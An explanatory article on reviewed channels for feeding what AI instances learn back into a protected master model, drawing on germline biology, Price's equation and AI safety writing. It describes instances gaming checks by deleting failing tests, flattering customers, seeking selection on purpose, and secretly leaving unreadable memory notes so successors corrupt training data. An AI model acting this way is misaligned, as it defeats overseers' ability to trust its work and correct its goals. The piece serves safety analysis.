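# Reviewed channels for returning what AI instances learn to the master weights

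## What is a reviewed channel from instances to a master version?

A reviewed channel is a procedure that lets the working copies of an AI system change the version from which their operator makes future copies, provided that each change first passes a review that can reject it. The proposal addresses a problem with running very large numbers of copies, which is that copies that learn on the job may also change in unwanted ways, and those changes would spread if the copies could pass them on directly. An operator can prevent this by keeping one protected set of files, the master version, and making every working copy, or instance, from it. But each new instance then starts without anything that earlier instances learned. A reviewed channel is meant to recover some of that learning.

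### What changes when an instance learns

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection carries a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes training as gradually adjusting the weights, which start out random, until the network responds usefully to its inputs. A snapshot of the weights therefore holds what the model knows. It is also a computer file, so an operator can copy it exactly and run as many instances as the hardware allows, all starting from the same weights.

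Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged once it goes into service. Telling the model in a chat that it did well doesn't change them, which Transformer considers fortunate for now. If every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it lose its original training over time. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, because new training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier.

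Most of what looks like memory in these systems is note-taking. Software saves text from earlier work in a separate database and adds passages from it to the model's context when they seem relevant. Transformer compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin. An essay by Pathways AI describes swarms of AI agents that do the same with massive databases of text files, often with clumsy results.

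An instance can also change in a stronger sense, through further training on its own work, which alters its weights. Low-rank adaptation, which Transformer likens to a sticky note in a cookbook, is one halfway form. It leaves the base weights untouched and adds a small set of trainable ones.

Notes are easier to review than changed weights. A reviewer can read a file of notes and strike out a line, but a network spreads what it has learned across all its weights, so the reviewer mostly has to run the altered model and watch what it does. Transformer reports a warning from the computer scientist Yejin Choi that the safety tests developers ran before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning afterwards. A protected master avoids this problem because every new instance starts with exactly the weights that developers tested.

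### A germline for software

The design in which an operator copies only the master has an old counterpart in biology. In *The Germ-Plasm*, published in English in 1893, Weismann argued that many-celled organisms contain a special hereditary substance, distinct from the substance of the perishable body. He held that no part of the body can make this germ-plasm afresh, and that germ-plasm "can only grow, multiply, and be transmitted from one generation to another". According to an earlier statement of the theory, quoted by Russell (1930), building the offspring's body does not use up all the germ-plasm, and a part stays "reserved unchanged". A stored master file is a close parallel, because running ten thousand instances does not change it.

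Biologists came to call the separation the Weismann barrier. It divides the germ cells, which give rise to the next generation, from the soma, which is all the other cells of the body. Changes in the soma are not inherited. Weismann rejected the view, now usually called Lamarckian inheritance after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, that parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. Zou, in an encyclopedia entry on *The Germ-Plasm*, lists environment, disease and training as the sources of such traits. Charles Darwin had proposed a mechanism for this kind of inheritance, in which body cells emit particles that travel to the germ cells and collect there. The equivalent in the AI design would be a channel from instances to the master version with no review.

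According to Lancaster University's *Theory of the germ plasm*, nineteenth-century Lamarckians thought of heredity as something like learning and memory. For AI the likeness becomes literal, since the channel would transmit what instances learn. A reviewed channel is thus a deliberate Lamarckian exception to a Weismann barrier, with a check that accepts or rejects what instances offer.

As Zou explains, Weismann allowed that outside conditions such as temperature could modify the germ-plasm directly. Similarly, a developer can retrain the master on newly chosen data without any instance's experience entering it. The barrier in animals comes from how the body develops, though biology has its exceptions, whereas in software it is a rule about who may write to a file, and it lasts as long as people and programs follow the rule.

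### Falling behind or inheriting everything

A master that never learns falls behind. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel stresses that much of what makes a worker useful is local. He recalls a biologist who said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel answered that nobody wants to build a separate training pipeline for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. People pick such things up as they work. Instances of a fixed master can keep notes about the slides, but each new instance has to start from those notes, with weights no better suited to the work than before.

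A master that absorbs everything has the opposite problem, because it inherits whatever its instances became. Some instances will have learned to recognise macrophages, but others may have learned to please an impatient customer at the expense of accuracy, or to satisfy a measure of success without doing the work it is meant to track. A goal variant is an instance whose effective aims differ from those the operator approved. If goal variants contribute more than other instances to the next master, perhaps because they score better, selection changes the population even though no one intended it. Drift is the general term for movement away from the approved version, which can also have other causes, such as errors in training.

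### Shulman's saved states and templates

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses both halves of this problem for emulations, programs that would mimic a human brain reliably enough to do a person's work. Like a set of weights, an emulation would be a file that an operator could copy or delete at will. Shulman considered groups of copies whose members would accept deletion for the sake of shared aims, and he saw more than one use for that willingness.

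Shulman thought that repeatedly replacing copies of an emulation with fresh ones from a saved state could keep their values stable. The operator saves an emulation in a known state, then studies copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software until their loyalties are clear. Every later copy starts with the same motives. Because experience might alter those motives, each copy works only for a short period before a fresh one replaces it, which prevents what Shulman called "ideological drift". Billions of such copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. He noted that they could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

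Shulman also thought it could make emulations better at their work. Thousands or millions of copies of one emulation would go through different courses of education. The operator would test how each performs, use the best to build the template for the next generation, and delete the others. He expected more from this cumulative improvement than from the one-time gain of always running workers at their freshest.

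These two proposals conflict. Resetting works because every copy begins in the state that the tests covered and ends before it can move far from that state. The template scheme takes a copy that has changed and performed better as a result, and makes it the new starting point, which the tests of the old template did not cover. Because the scheme picks winners by performance, it would also keep any change of values that happens to raise performance. Shulman recognised this danger in whole economies of emulations, where he feared that competition could force the adoption of alterations that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or changed values, but he did not apply the point to his own templates. Even the resetting scheme allows some untested change. For jobs that outlast the peak state, he suggested taking a new snapshot after an emulation had absorbed the relevant material and copying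 that one, so the operator would be copying a mind that had learned something since its tests.

Two repairs can be built from ideas in Shulman's paper. An operator could repeat all the tests on each new template before copying it, which would already be a reviewed channel. An operator could also reuse a successful training method without copying the mind it produced. Shulman remarked that some educational techniques, once found, would work on unrelated emulations, so a clean copy of the old template could take the course that had produced the winning emulation. How widely this would work depends on how many of the useful techniques suit only one particular mind, a question he left open.

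The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, with objections relevant to both sides of the dilemma. He wrote that a system that allows only brief copies of a single central emulation could suffer from "greatly reduced innovation". Letting copies adapt to different tasks does not solve this by itself, because there may be no easy way to merge them later into one mind with all their adaptations. The copy with the best average performance across tasks may do much worse at each task than that task's specialist. Hanson also doubted what he took to be Shulman's assumption that a mind's values fit into a small file that is easy to store and reproduce. When parts of a large system adapt separately to local circumstances, their values may also diverge, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

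That last disagreement affects how hard review would be. If a model stored its aims separately from its skills, a channel could copy only the skills, and review would be fairly easy. Neural networks seem closer to Hanson's picture because they spread what they learn so widely, though it may still be possible to separate a skill from an aim. Keeping a master version unchanged looks easier. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly, far into the future. But preserving values this way would not be enough for an operator who also wants to update the master's skills.

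### Patel's central model

Patel extended the idea from emulations to the descendants of present language models. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, he imagined a company run by a central AI called mega-Sundar, after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai. It would keep making specialised copies of itself and reabsorbing what they had learned, so that it could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. Patel compared this with Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers, but he expected something more efficient than averaging, and mentioned written summaries, shared internal representations and surgical edits to the weights. He was 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

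Patel's essay doesn't include a gate to review the changes that copies send back. He supposed that managers and staff in a firm made of copies would have no conflicting aims, since all of them would follow one coherent vision, and that the remaining conflict would be between the AI executives and the human shareholders. Such agreement among copies is plausible on their first day, but less so once they have spent months on separate work and send their changes back to the centre, which is the case Hanson had raised. Patel also considered letting departments evolve by giving more money and computing power to those that performed well, which would add a second source of selection.

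Patel's December essay describes a version that leaves more natural room for review, an idea he credits to Beren Millidge. Agents might go out, do jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind model", which would absorb it in batches. Someone could examine each batch before the model absorbs it, while constant reabsorption offers no obvious point to stop and check. Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would often see something important that all the others had missed. If he is right, a channel that admits lessons from a modest share of instances would still capture a much larger share of what all the instances learn, though it could miss rare lessons that only a few of them encounter.

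### One lesson from collection to rollback

An invented case shows the parts of a generic channel. A coding instance maintains the booking software of a small airline, whose automatic tests fail every night and pass every morning. After some hours, it finds that the tests assume the airline's local time, but the server that runs them changes date earlier. The instance sets the time zone explicitly, and the failures stop. Thousands of other instances could use this lesson. Meanwhile, an instance at another company stops the same failures by deleting the tests.

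The operator begins with collection, which means saving a record of what each instance did. In his conference talk *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises* (2026), Samuel Denton of the company Applied Compute also starts with a batch of records, from an agent that works but makes mistakes, and asks how to turn them into a better model. Besides the lesson, such records include the airline's code, the false starts and the instance's general way of working, so a careful operator also notes which instance produced each one and which version it was running.

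The operator next selects which records to keep. A simple rule would keep every record that ends with all tests passing, so both instances would contribute to the next master. A programmer could tell the two records apart in a minute by reading them, but with millions of records the operator will probably rely on an automatic score. Behavior that scores well, including deleting tests, will then become more common in the material.

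Transfer puts the chosen material into a copy of the master's weights. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, so here the copy learns to answer as the airline's instance did. Model merging combines the weights of separately trained models by arithmetic, without training on their data. In each round of federated averaging, copies train locally and a server averages their weights or weight changes. Merging and averaging require instances whose weights have changed, so of the three methods, only distillation works for an instance that just kept notes. Each method produces a candidate master, and the update is the difference between it and the current master.

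The next step is review at the gate, which can cover single lessons, the training data, the update or the finished candidate. An operator can check at several of these points. For the airline's lesson, reviewers would want to know whether the candidate now recognises time-zone faults, whether it has lost any earlier abilities, and whether it deletes tests when a repair proves hard. They also need to choose what to compare it with. Suppose they tolerate a rise of one percentage point in the rate at which a candidate deletes inconvenient tests. Twenty candidates in a row could each pass when compared with their immediate predecessor while the rate rose by twenty points. Reviewers would detect this rise if they compared every candidate with a fixed reference, such as an early approved version.

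After approval, the candidate is released as the new master, and new instances start from it. Instances of the old version may still be running, and the operator has to decide whether to retire them at once or let them finish. If they finish, the next collection will include records from both versions. Release can also spread a mistake. If the new master has a habit of deleting tests, every instance that starts from it will inherit the habit, whereas a single instance with that habit would harm only one company.

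If that happens, the operator can roll back to the previous master, which it keeps, but this also removes every good lesson in the same update, including the one about time zones. With a log of which lessons went into which version, the operator can redo the update without the bad one. Restoring the old weights doesn't repair anything the faulty instances already did for their customers. Those instances' records also remain in storage, and unless the operator removes them, the same bad lesson will turn up again in the next round of collection.

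## How could unwanted goals be selected if only the master is copied?

Natural selection needs individuals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and some parents that contribute more to the next generation than others. If every instance is copied from one master, new instances inherit nothing from earlier ones, even if some of those did far better than others.

A channel restores inheritance, because the new master resembles the instances its operator built it from. Instances vary because they serve different customers and do different tasks. Some contribute more than others if the operator keeps more of their records or gives them a larger weight in an average. The master can then evolve even though no instance copies itself. Shulman's templates, built from the best performers, would have evolved this way.

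### A Price equation for the master

In 1970, George Price published a general equation that separates the part of a change that comes from selection from the rest. He soon extended it beyond genetics. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* describes it as applying to any mode of transmission, including learning and culture, so it should also apply to AI instances and their master.

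Let z be any trait an operator can measure, such as the percentage of difficult repairs in which a coding instance deletes the test. The master starts with the value z₀. Each instance changes by d during use and ends with z = z₀ + d. Its contribution to the new master, w, might be the number of its records in the training data or its weight in an average. The change in transfer, δ, is the difference between the instance's trait and the trait of its share of the new master. A master built from many instances has many parents, and *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) handles such cases by assigning each parent a fraction of the descendant.

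The new master's trait is the average of z + δ over all the instances, weighted by their contributions. If E stands for a plain average over instances, then

new z₀ = E(wz)/mean(w) + E(wδ)/mean(w)

The covariance of w and z is a number that is positive when instances with more of the trait tend to contribute more. By definition it equals E(wz) − mean(w) × E(z), which means that E(wz)/mean(w) equals E(z) + Cov(w, z)/mean(w). Every instance started at z₀, so E(z) is z₀ + E(d). Putting these together gives

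new z₀ − old z₀ = E(d) + Cov(w, z)/mean(w) + E(wδ)/mean(w)

The first term is shared drift in use, or how far the average instance moved while it worked. The second is selection, and the third is change in transfer. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the standard equation step by step. That equation has only the last two terms because it compares offspring directly with their parents. This version also needs the first term because it compares one master with the next, and the instances, which are the parents here, changed in between.

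A small example illustrates the three terms. Suppose a master deletes tests in 2% of difficult repairs. After a month, two of its four instances still do so at that rate, the third does so in 4% of cases and the fourth in 8%. The average is now 4%, so shared drift accounts for two percentage points, although half of the instances did not change. The operator takes 10 records each from the first two instances, 20 from the third and 40 from the fourth, which has the most passing tests. Weighted by records, the average is 5.5%, so selection adds another 1.5 points. The operator then trains a candidate on these records, and it deletes tests in 5% of cases. Transfer therefore removed half a point, and the total rise is three points.

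The equation is true by definition and predicts nothing on its own. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team. He replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. An operator who measures a trait in the old master, the instances and the candidate can work out which term of the equation accounts for the change, and each term needs a different remedy. For example, a fairer way of choosing records would not reduce the two points of shared drift.

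### Fifty cycles of a weak correlation

Suppose an operator ranks its instances by task score, keeps the records of the top 10% and weights those equally. Suppose also that some goal trait, such as a willingness to please customers at the expense of accuracy, has a correlation of 0.05 with the score. This link is so weak that differences in score account for only 0.25% of the variation in the trait. Selection would be about as strong if one instance in a hundred had an unwanted aim and the aim nearly doubled that instance's chance of reaching the top 10%.

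Plant and animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a standard measure called the selection intensity, which is the distance between the average of the chosen group and the population average, in standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the intensity depends only on the fraction kept. *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2023) gives 0.798 for the top half, 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.665 for the top 1%. A second trait correlated with the score moves by the intensity times the correlation, as Walsh and Lynch derive in their textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*. In this case the master moves by 1.755 × 0.05, or about 0.088 standard deviations per cycle.

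One such step would be hard to notice, because the average instance of the new master would stand between the 53rd and 54th percentiles of the old population. But fifty steps of the same size, or about a year of weekly updates, would add up to about 4.4 standard deviations. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the original instances would have reached that level.

Keeping more of the instances slows the change in goals, but it slows improvement by the same proportion. If the operator keeps the top half, the goal trait moves by 0.04 standard deviations per cycle and the score by at most 0.798. In both cases the goal trait moves 0.05 standard deviations for every standard deviation of improvement in the score. An operator who keeps more instances and runs more cycles to reach the same performance will therefore end up with the same change in goals. If scores partly reflect luck, the operator gets less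 lasting improvement for that change.

The total of 4.4 depends on assumptions that may fail over fifty cycles. Frank points out that Price's equation doesn't contain enough information to follow many rounds of selection, and Walsh and Lynch warn that the response after several generations is much less predictable than the first one. The calculation assumes that instances spread out around each new master as widely as they did around the old one, that transfer carries the whole trait, and that the correlation stays the same. It also leaves out shared drift. Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

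| Change to the assumptions | Movement after 50 cycles, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| Transfer carries only half of each instance's change | 2.2 |
| The spread among instances shrinks by 5% each cycle | 1.6 |
| Use or retraining undoes a tenth of the accumulated change each cycle | 0.9 |
| The correlation keeps its size, but its sign is random each cycle | typically 0.6, in either direction |

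One of these assumptions is that variation is renewed. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* explains that selection among clones soon stops working, because it uses up the genetic differences among them and only mutation can create new ones. A population copied from one master is an extreme case, since every instance in a batch starts with the same weights. Selection can continue only if the instances' work keeps creating differences among them. It probably will as long as their customers and tasks differ, but any trait with an upper limit, such as the share of tests deleted, must eventually stop increasing.

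Incomplete transfer is less reassuring than the table suggests, because a method that carries over half of every change also loses half of every skill. An operator would need a method that loses goals faster than skills. The last row of the table shows that the result depends heavily on whether scoring errors are consistent. If the errors reward a different accidental trait each month, most of the changes to the master cancel out, but scoring that gives full marks for deleting a test pushes the master in the same direction every time.

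### Three pathways to changed goals

None of this explains why the instances' goals would change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 series on the online forum LessWrong, describes three ways this could happen to AI agents that keep learning after release.

The first is that developers lose control over how training generalises. Before release, a company can choose its training tasks carefully and remove those that reward bad behavior. An agent that learns on the job trains on whatever work it gets, and its new objective is to do well at that work. The post compares this with how jobs change people. Those who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. It also cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding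 obvious signs of AI use. The results of such training are hard to predict because training on a narrow task can produce bad behavior in apparently unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

This pathway mostly adds to shared drift in the equation. If most instances do sales work, most of them will move in the same direction, and the master will too, even without selection. Differences between jobs also create variation for selection to act on. According to the post, better character training, which aims to give a model stable values, should help. The post mentions a protocol that would give the model a little of this training each day before returning it to work. That would resemble the fourth row of the table, where the change levels off because something keeps pulling the master back.

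The second pathway is value systematisation, Richard Ngo's term for a process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His main example is a person with ordinary moral intuitions who becomes a utilitarian and now cares mainly about maximising welfare. That person might become more concerned about animals, but Ngo also mentions an extreme version in which someone concludes that mass murder is justified because it would end all suffering.

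According to the post, this would probably begin with agents reflecting on their goals, which several things could prompt. An agent's goals may conflict, as when being helpful would cause harm. Its developers may ask it to reflect, as Anthropic does in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. It may face a situation where nobody has clear preferences for it to follow, or change its mind about what exists, for example by deciding that consciousness is an illusion after having valued conscious welfare. Several other researchers disagree about how likely this kind of reflection is, as the post acknowledges. Its argument that the conclusions could persist seems stronger, since a model without memory loses them when a chat ends, but an agent that learns can save them.

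Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, similarly argued that ordinary learning could affect an agent's alignment. An agent might learn which folder a certain report belongs in, but it might also learn a belief such as "LLM agents are a type of person", which could alter how it applies the values it was trained on. Herd thought preventing such learning would be desirable but difficult. If many instances reach the same conclusion by reasoning, it enters the master as shared drift, which an operator who looked only for unequal contributions would miss.

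The third pathway is memetic spread, in which goals pass from one instance to another as ideas do between people. As evidence, the post cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopt and that persuade users to invoke them in other chats, share prompts that bring them out, and post descriptions of them online. These personas relied on people to spread, but instances that share a memory bank could influence one another directly. The post gives an early example, coding agents that read the same instruction file.

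A shared memory bank also weakens the protection that a master version offers. Even if the master's weights stay fixed, a note written by one instance could change the behavior of thousands of others within the same cycle. By the time the operator collects records, a goal that began in one instance could be part of the drift the instances share. The post suggests that the pathways could compound, with an agent picking up a bad goal from its work, using reflection to generalize it, and then passing it on.

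According to the post, all three pathways are more dangerous when updates are opaque (people cannot read them) and unbounded (an agent can move arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested). If the master is replaced every week, even small updates can add up to an unbounded change.

### Instances that try to pass on their goals

So far the instances have not tried to get selected. The operator selects for performance, and a goal that happens to accompany performance is selected with it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a more general principle that we should expect AIs to have patterns of thought that lead to behavior that gets those patterns selected. A pattern can meet this condition by accident. For example, a habit of flattering customers spreads if flattery raises scores, even if no instance knows how the operator chooses records.

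An instance could also seek selection deliberately. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends an older worry about AIs that aim for reward to several other motivations that selection would favor equally. One instance might want a high score for its own sake, while another might want it as a means to some distant outcome. An operator ranking them by results could not tell either from an instance that wanted to do good work. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it.

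The difference affects what an operator can do. If flattery spreads because customers' ratings reward it, the operator can stop using the ratings, and the correlation should disappear. But an instance that wants to influence the next master can adapt to whatever score replaces them, so the correlation would return and could become much stronger. With a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.05, the master in the earlier example would pass 4.4 standard deviations in nine cycles. Such an instance could also affect the other terms of the equation by writing notes that change its fellow instances or producing records that teach its goal especially well.

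Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that if influence-seeking values and values concerned only with the current task both occasionally appear, the influence-seeking ones are more likely to spread. An instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to make future instances share its values, because they would then work for the same ends, while an instance that only wants to finish its current task has no such reason. Mallen considers many influence-seeking values dangerous. Paul Christiano raised a related concern in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he wrote that training can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence.

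Mallen imagines an AI that sometimes notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AIs. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it leaves a note in a memory bank that humans cannot read, to make later instances care more about the issue. After many such notes, instances might care enough to secretly corrupt the training data of future models. Testing before release would miss this if the AI rarely or never behaved that way during testing.

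The argument establishes a motive, but an instance also needs a way to act on it, and Mallen notes that some forms of training would not provide one. When people's ratings determine what training reinforces, an instance has no obvious way to send a message to its successors. It would have to game the ratings, perhaps together with other instances, and even then it might not be able to pass on anything specific. Instances could send messages much more easily if a new master were trained directly on text they wrote. An operator can therefore reduce this risk by choosing what kind of material the channel carries.

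Ordinary selection for performance may also work against patient schemes. An instance that spends effort on influencing its successors has less left for its task, so a rival that cares only about this month's score should usually rank higher. This argument is weaker if the scheming takes almost no effort, as a one-line note would, or if the schemer works hard because it wants to be chosen. Mallen calls the whole risk speculative and says that there are no clear concrete examples of it yet. There is more reason to worry about accidental selection, since it needs only a flawed score, and developers have repeatedly seen models exploit those.

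### Choosing instances at random

Giving every instance the same weight or choosing instances at random would not fully avoid the problem. Equal weighting removes the selection term, because a contribution that never varies cannot have a covariance with anything. For the four coding instances, it would lower the average from 5.5% to 4%. But the master started at 2%, so the two percentage points of shared drift remain, along with any change in transfer.

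Random choice removes selection only on average. Gardner shows how to leave chance out of the selection term by defining each parent's fitness as its expected contribution, which is the same for every instance under random choice. The sample the operator draws will still differ somewhat from the population. With a sample of 100 instances, the typical error is 0.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.088 that selection produced in one cycle. These errors are random in direction, so over fifty cycles they would typically add up to about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 4.4 from steady selection. With samples of 10,000, the fifty-cycle total would be about 0.07.

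Equal treatment is also hard to achieve. If the operator samples records at random, instances that produce more records count for more. If it samples instances at random, it can only choose from those still running when it collects, and customers may have shut down the ones they disliked. Either way, how much an instance contributes can become correlated with a goal, even though nobody ranked the instances. Even if every instance counts equally, one that has changed enormously can shift the average. If one instance in a thousand moves by 50 standard deviations, the average moves by 0.05 standard deviations.

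Selection can also happen inside each instance before the operator collects anything. An instance that trains on its own successes strengthens whatever behavior scored well, and one that edits its notes keeps those that seemed to help. Price's equation also applies at this lower level, with behaviors or notes in place of instances, much as biologists use it to study selection within and between groups. Changes that look like shared drift from the master's side may therefore come from selection within thousands of separate instances, all working under the same flawed score. Sampling those instances at random would pass these changes on to the next master in full.

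Random choice also has a drawback, since the instance that solved the time-zone problem would count no more than one that learned nothing. And it applies only to the choice of instances, so an operator who trains several candidates and releases whichever one passes review is selecting again.

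## What do biology and simulated evolution show about inheriting what is learned?

An animal's body poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its cells all descend from one fertilised egg, but some acquire mutations. A mutant cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants in the body, whether or not it still performs its function. Cancer is the best-known example. Biologists call such a cell lineage selfish because of its effects, without implying a motive.

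### Why many animals set germ cells aside early

In *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), the biologist Leo Buss argued that the Weismann barrier helps keep selfish cell lineages in check. Early in development, many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm. A mutant lineage that arises later in the liver or skin may still kill the animal, but it cannot pass into the next generation. Richard Michod later modeled this conflict mathematically. In his models, a separate germline is one of several traits that reduce selection among cells and so let selection act on whole organisms. However fast a body cell divides, it contributes nothing to the offspring, so the selection term for body cells in the Price equation is zero.

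Plants do not separate their germ cells early in development. They grow from small groups of dividing cells at the tips of their shoots, and the same group can produce leaves for years before it produces flowers, so a mutation in one branch can reach the seeds. Corals and sponges also form germ cells from other tissue throughout life. Selfish lineages can be limited in other ways. In plants, rigid walls hold cells in place, which stops a mutant lineage from spreading as a cancer spreads through an animal. A plant grown from seed also starts as a single cell, so its cells are almost genetically identical at first. Some biologists think early separation evolved instead because germ cells that divide less often collect fewer harmful mutations.

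Instances copied from one master already have the equivalent of a single-cell start. A reviewed channel makes the population more like a plant, because instances that have worked for a long time can contribute to the next generation. Plants suggest that this can work if a bad variant stays where it arose. By contrast, Tasmanian devils infect one another with cancer cells when they bite, and the cancer has long outlived the animal it started in without ever entering a germ cell. A bad variant could similarly spread between instances through a shared memory bank without entering the protected master.

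### Two narrow channels in nature

Bacteria have no separate germline, and many add to their own genomes during life. When a virus injects its DNA, the proteins of a defence system called CRISPR can capture a short fragment and insert it at a particular site in the bacterium's chromosome. The cell makes RNA copies of the stored fragments, and these copies guide cutting proteins to any matching DNA. When the cell divides, its daughter cells inherit the fragments and the resistance they provide.

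This is a very restricted form of Lamarckian inheritance, since the channel admits only short pieces of DNA and puts them all in one place. But if the system stores a fragment of the bacterium's own chromosome, the cutting proteins may attack that chromosome and kill the cell. Many bacteria are partly protected because their proteins cut only where a short marker sequence lies beside the match. The storage site lacks this marker, so the proteins do not cut the stored pieces. Apart from such safeguards, the main check is that cells with a harmful fragment tend to die.

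Experiences such as a change of diet can alter some epigenetic marks, which are chemical marks on DNA and its packaging proteins that affect which genes a cell uses. In mammals, the cells that will become eggs or sperm remove most of these marks, whether or not they were useful, and the embryo removes many more after fertilisation. Some survive, especially on transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can insert themselves elsewhere in the genome. Removing the marks that silence these elements could allow them to move. In one strain of mice, a mark of this kind affects coat colour, and mothers pass part of the effect on to their pups. The process does not test whether a surviving mark will help the offspring.

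An operator could combine the two approaches by discarding the changed instance and admitting only short lessons in a fixed format. The time-zone lesson would fit that format, and a reviewer could read it. But a bad lesson such as "delete tests that keep failing" would fit too, so the lessons would still need review, though the narrow format would make that easier.

### Inheriting the ability to learn

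An operator could also improve how well instances learn without passing on anything they learned. The idea comes from the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution even if what was learned was never inherited. If animals benefit from a skill they have to learn, any inherited change that makes it easier to learn will tend to spread. Later generations will learn it faster and may eventually be born with part of it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

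Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated this with a deliberately extreme simulation. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them is useful. Each connection has a gene that fixes it as present, fixes it as absent or leaves it as a switch for the organism to set. At first, about half the connections are switches, and the rest are evenly divided between right and wrong settings. An organism can try random switch settings up to 1,000 times in its life. The sooner it finds the useful arrangement, the more offspring it tends to have.

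Without learning, evolution has to search more than a million combinations, because 19 right connections out of 20 give an organism no more advantage than none. A learning organism with ten right genes and ten switches has only 1,024 possible settings, so it has about a 62% chance of finding the right one in 1,000 tries. One with 15 right genes and five switches needs only about 32 tries on average, so it will usually have more offspring. In the simulation, learning populations found the good arrangement after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never found it. No organism passed on its switch settings. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the simulation, explains that learning gives value to an incomplete set of the right genes, which would otherwise be useless.

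To apply this to a master, an operator could make ten slightly different versions, let instances of each work and learn for a month, and see which version's instances learned best. The operator would then use that version's original weights as the next master and discard everything the instances had learned. Choosing one version out of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits of information, whereas a set of training records can contain whole messages. An instance could therefore influence its successors only by affecting which version was chosen.

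Selection would still operate, however. If the score rewards deleting tests, the winner may be the version whose instances learn to delete them most readily, and after many rounds the habit could become part of the starting weights. The method also takes a month of work from all ten versions to make one choice, and it discards the time-zone lesson itself. Hinton and Nowlan noted that organisms could hardly write such lessons into their genes directly, because they would have to work backwards through learning and development to find which genes would produce the learned trait. An operator has an easier task because it can copy an instance's changed weights.

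### Lamarckian and Darwinian populations in simulation

Simulations can compare Darwinian and Lamarckian inheritance directly. In most of them, both populations learn during life. Darwinian offspring start from the genes their parents were born with, so their parents' learning can help them only through the Baldwin effect, while Lamarckian offspring also receive what their parents learned.

Lamarckian inheritance often does better when the environment stays the same. In *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023), which evolved the bodies and behavior of robots, the Lamarckian population ended about 25% fitter than the Darwinian one and reached the Darwinian population's final fitness halfway through the run. However, *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks* describes earlier work in which Lamarckian search was faster but usually got stuck on a local optimum (a solution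 better than similar ones but not the best overall), while the Baldwin effect could lead to the best solution. It also describes other experiments that favored the Lamarckian method.

Inheriting what is learned can become a disadvantage when the environment changes. In *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments*, Sasaki and Tokoro (1999) compared populations of simulated agents that passed on different amounts of what they learned. When the environment changed, populations that passed on less behaved more stably and adapted better, and those that passed on nothing did best.

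An earlier paper by the same researchers, from 1997, shows how this can happen. They simulated 100 agents that had to distinguish food from poison. Each agent started with 500 units of energy, gained 10 when it ate food and lost 10 when it ate poison. Its final energy determined its chances of having offspring. In the first experiment, only two of the four edible kinds of item and two of the four poisonous kinds appeared at a time, and the set changed every 20 generations. The Lamarckian agents adapted to each new set almost immediately, but learning it overwrote what they had inherited about the previous one, so their scores rose and fell without lasting improvement. The Darwinian agents improved slowly and overtook them after about 1,000 generations. When the researchers trained agents from later generations on all eight kinds together, the Darwinian agents learned to tell them apart, while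 the Lamarckian agents kept making many errors.

In the second experiment, food and poison swapped places every 50 generations. The Lamarckian agents did much worse than in the first experiment. The Darwinian agents eventually did almost as well as they had in the first, but this took thousands of generations. They still made many mistakes at birth under either arrangement, but they had evolved to quickly learn which was food and which was poison.

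The first experiment more closely resembles an AI company's situation, because the rule never changed and the agents only saw different parts of it. Similarly, one month's customers are only a sample of the people a model will serve. Updating the master with each month's lessons without protecting older ones would risk the same catastrophic forgetting.

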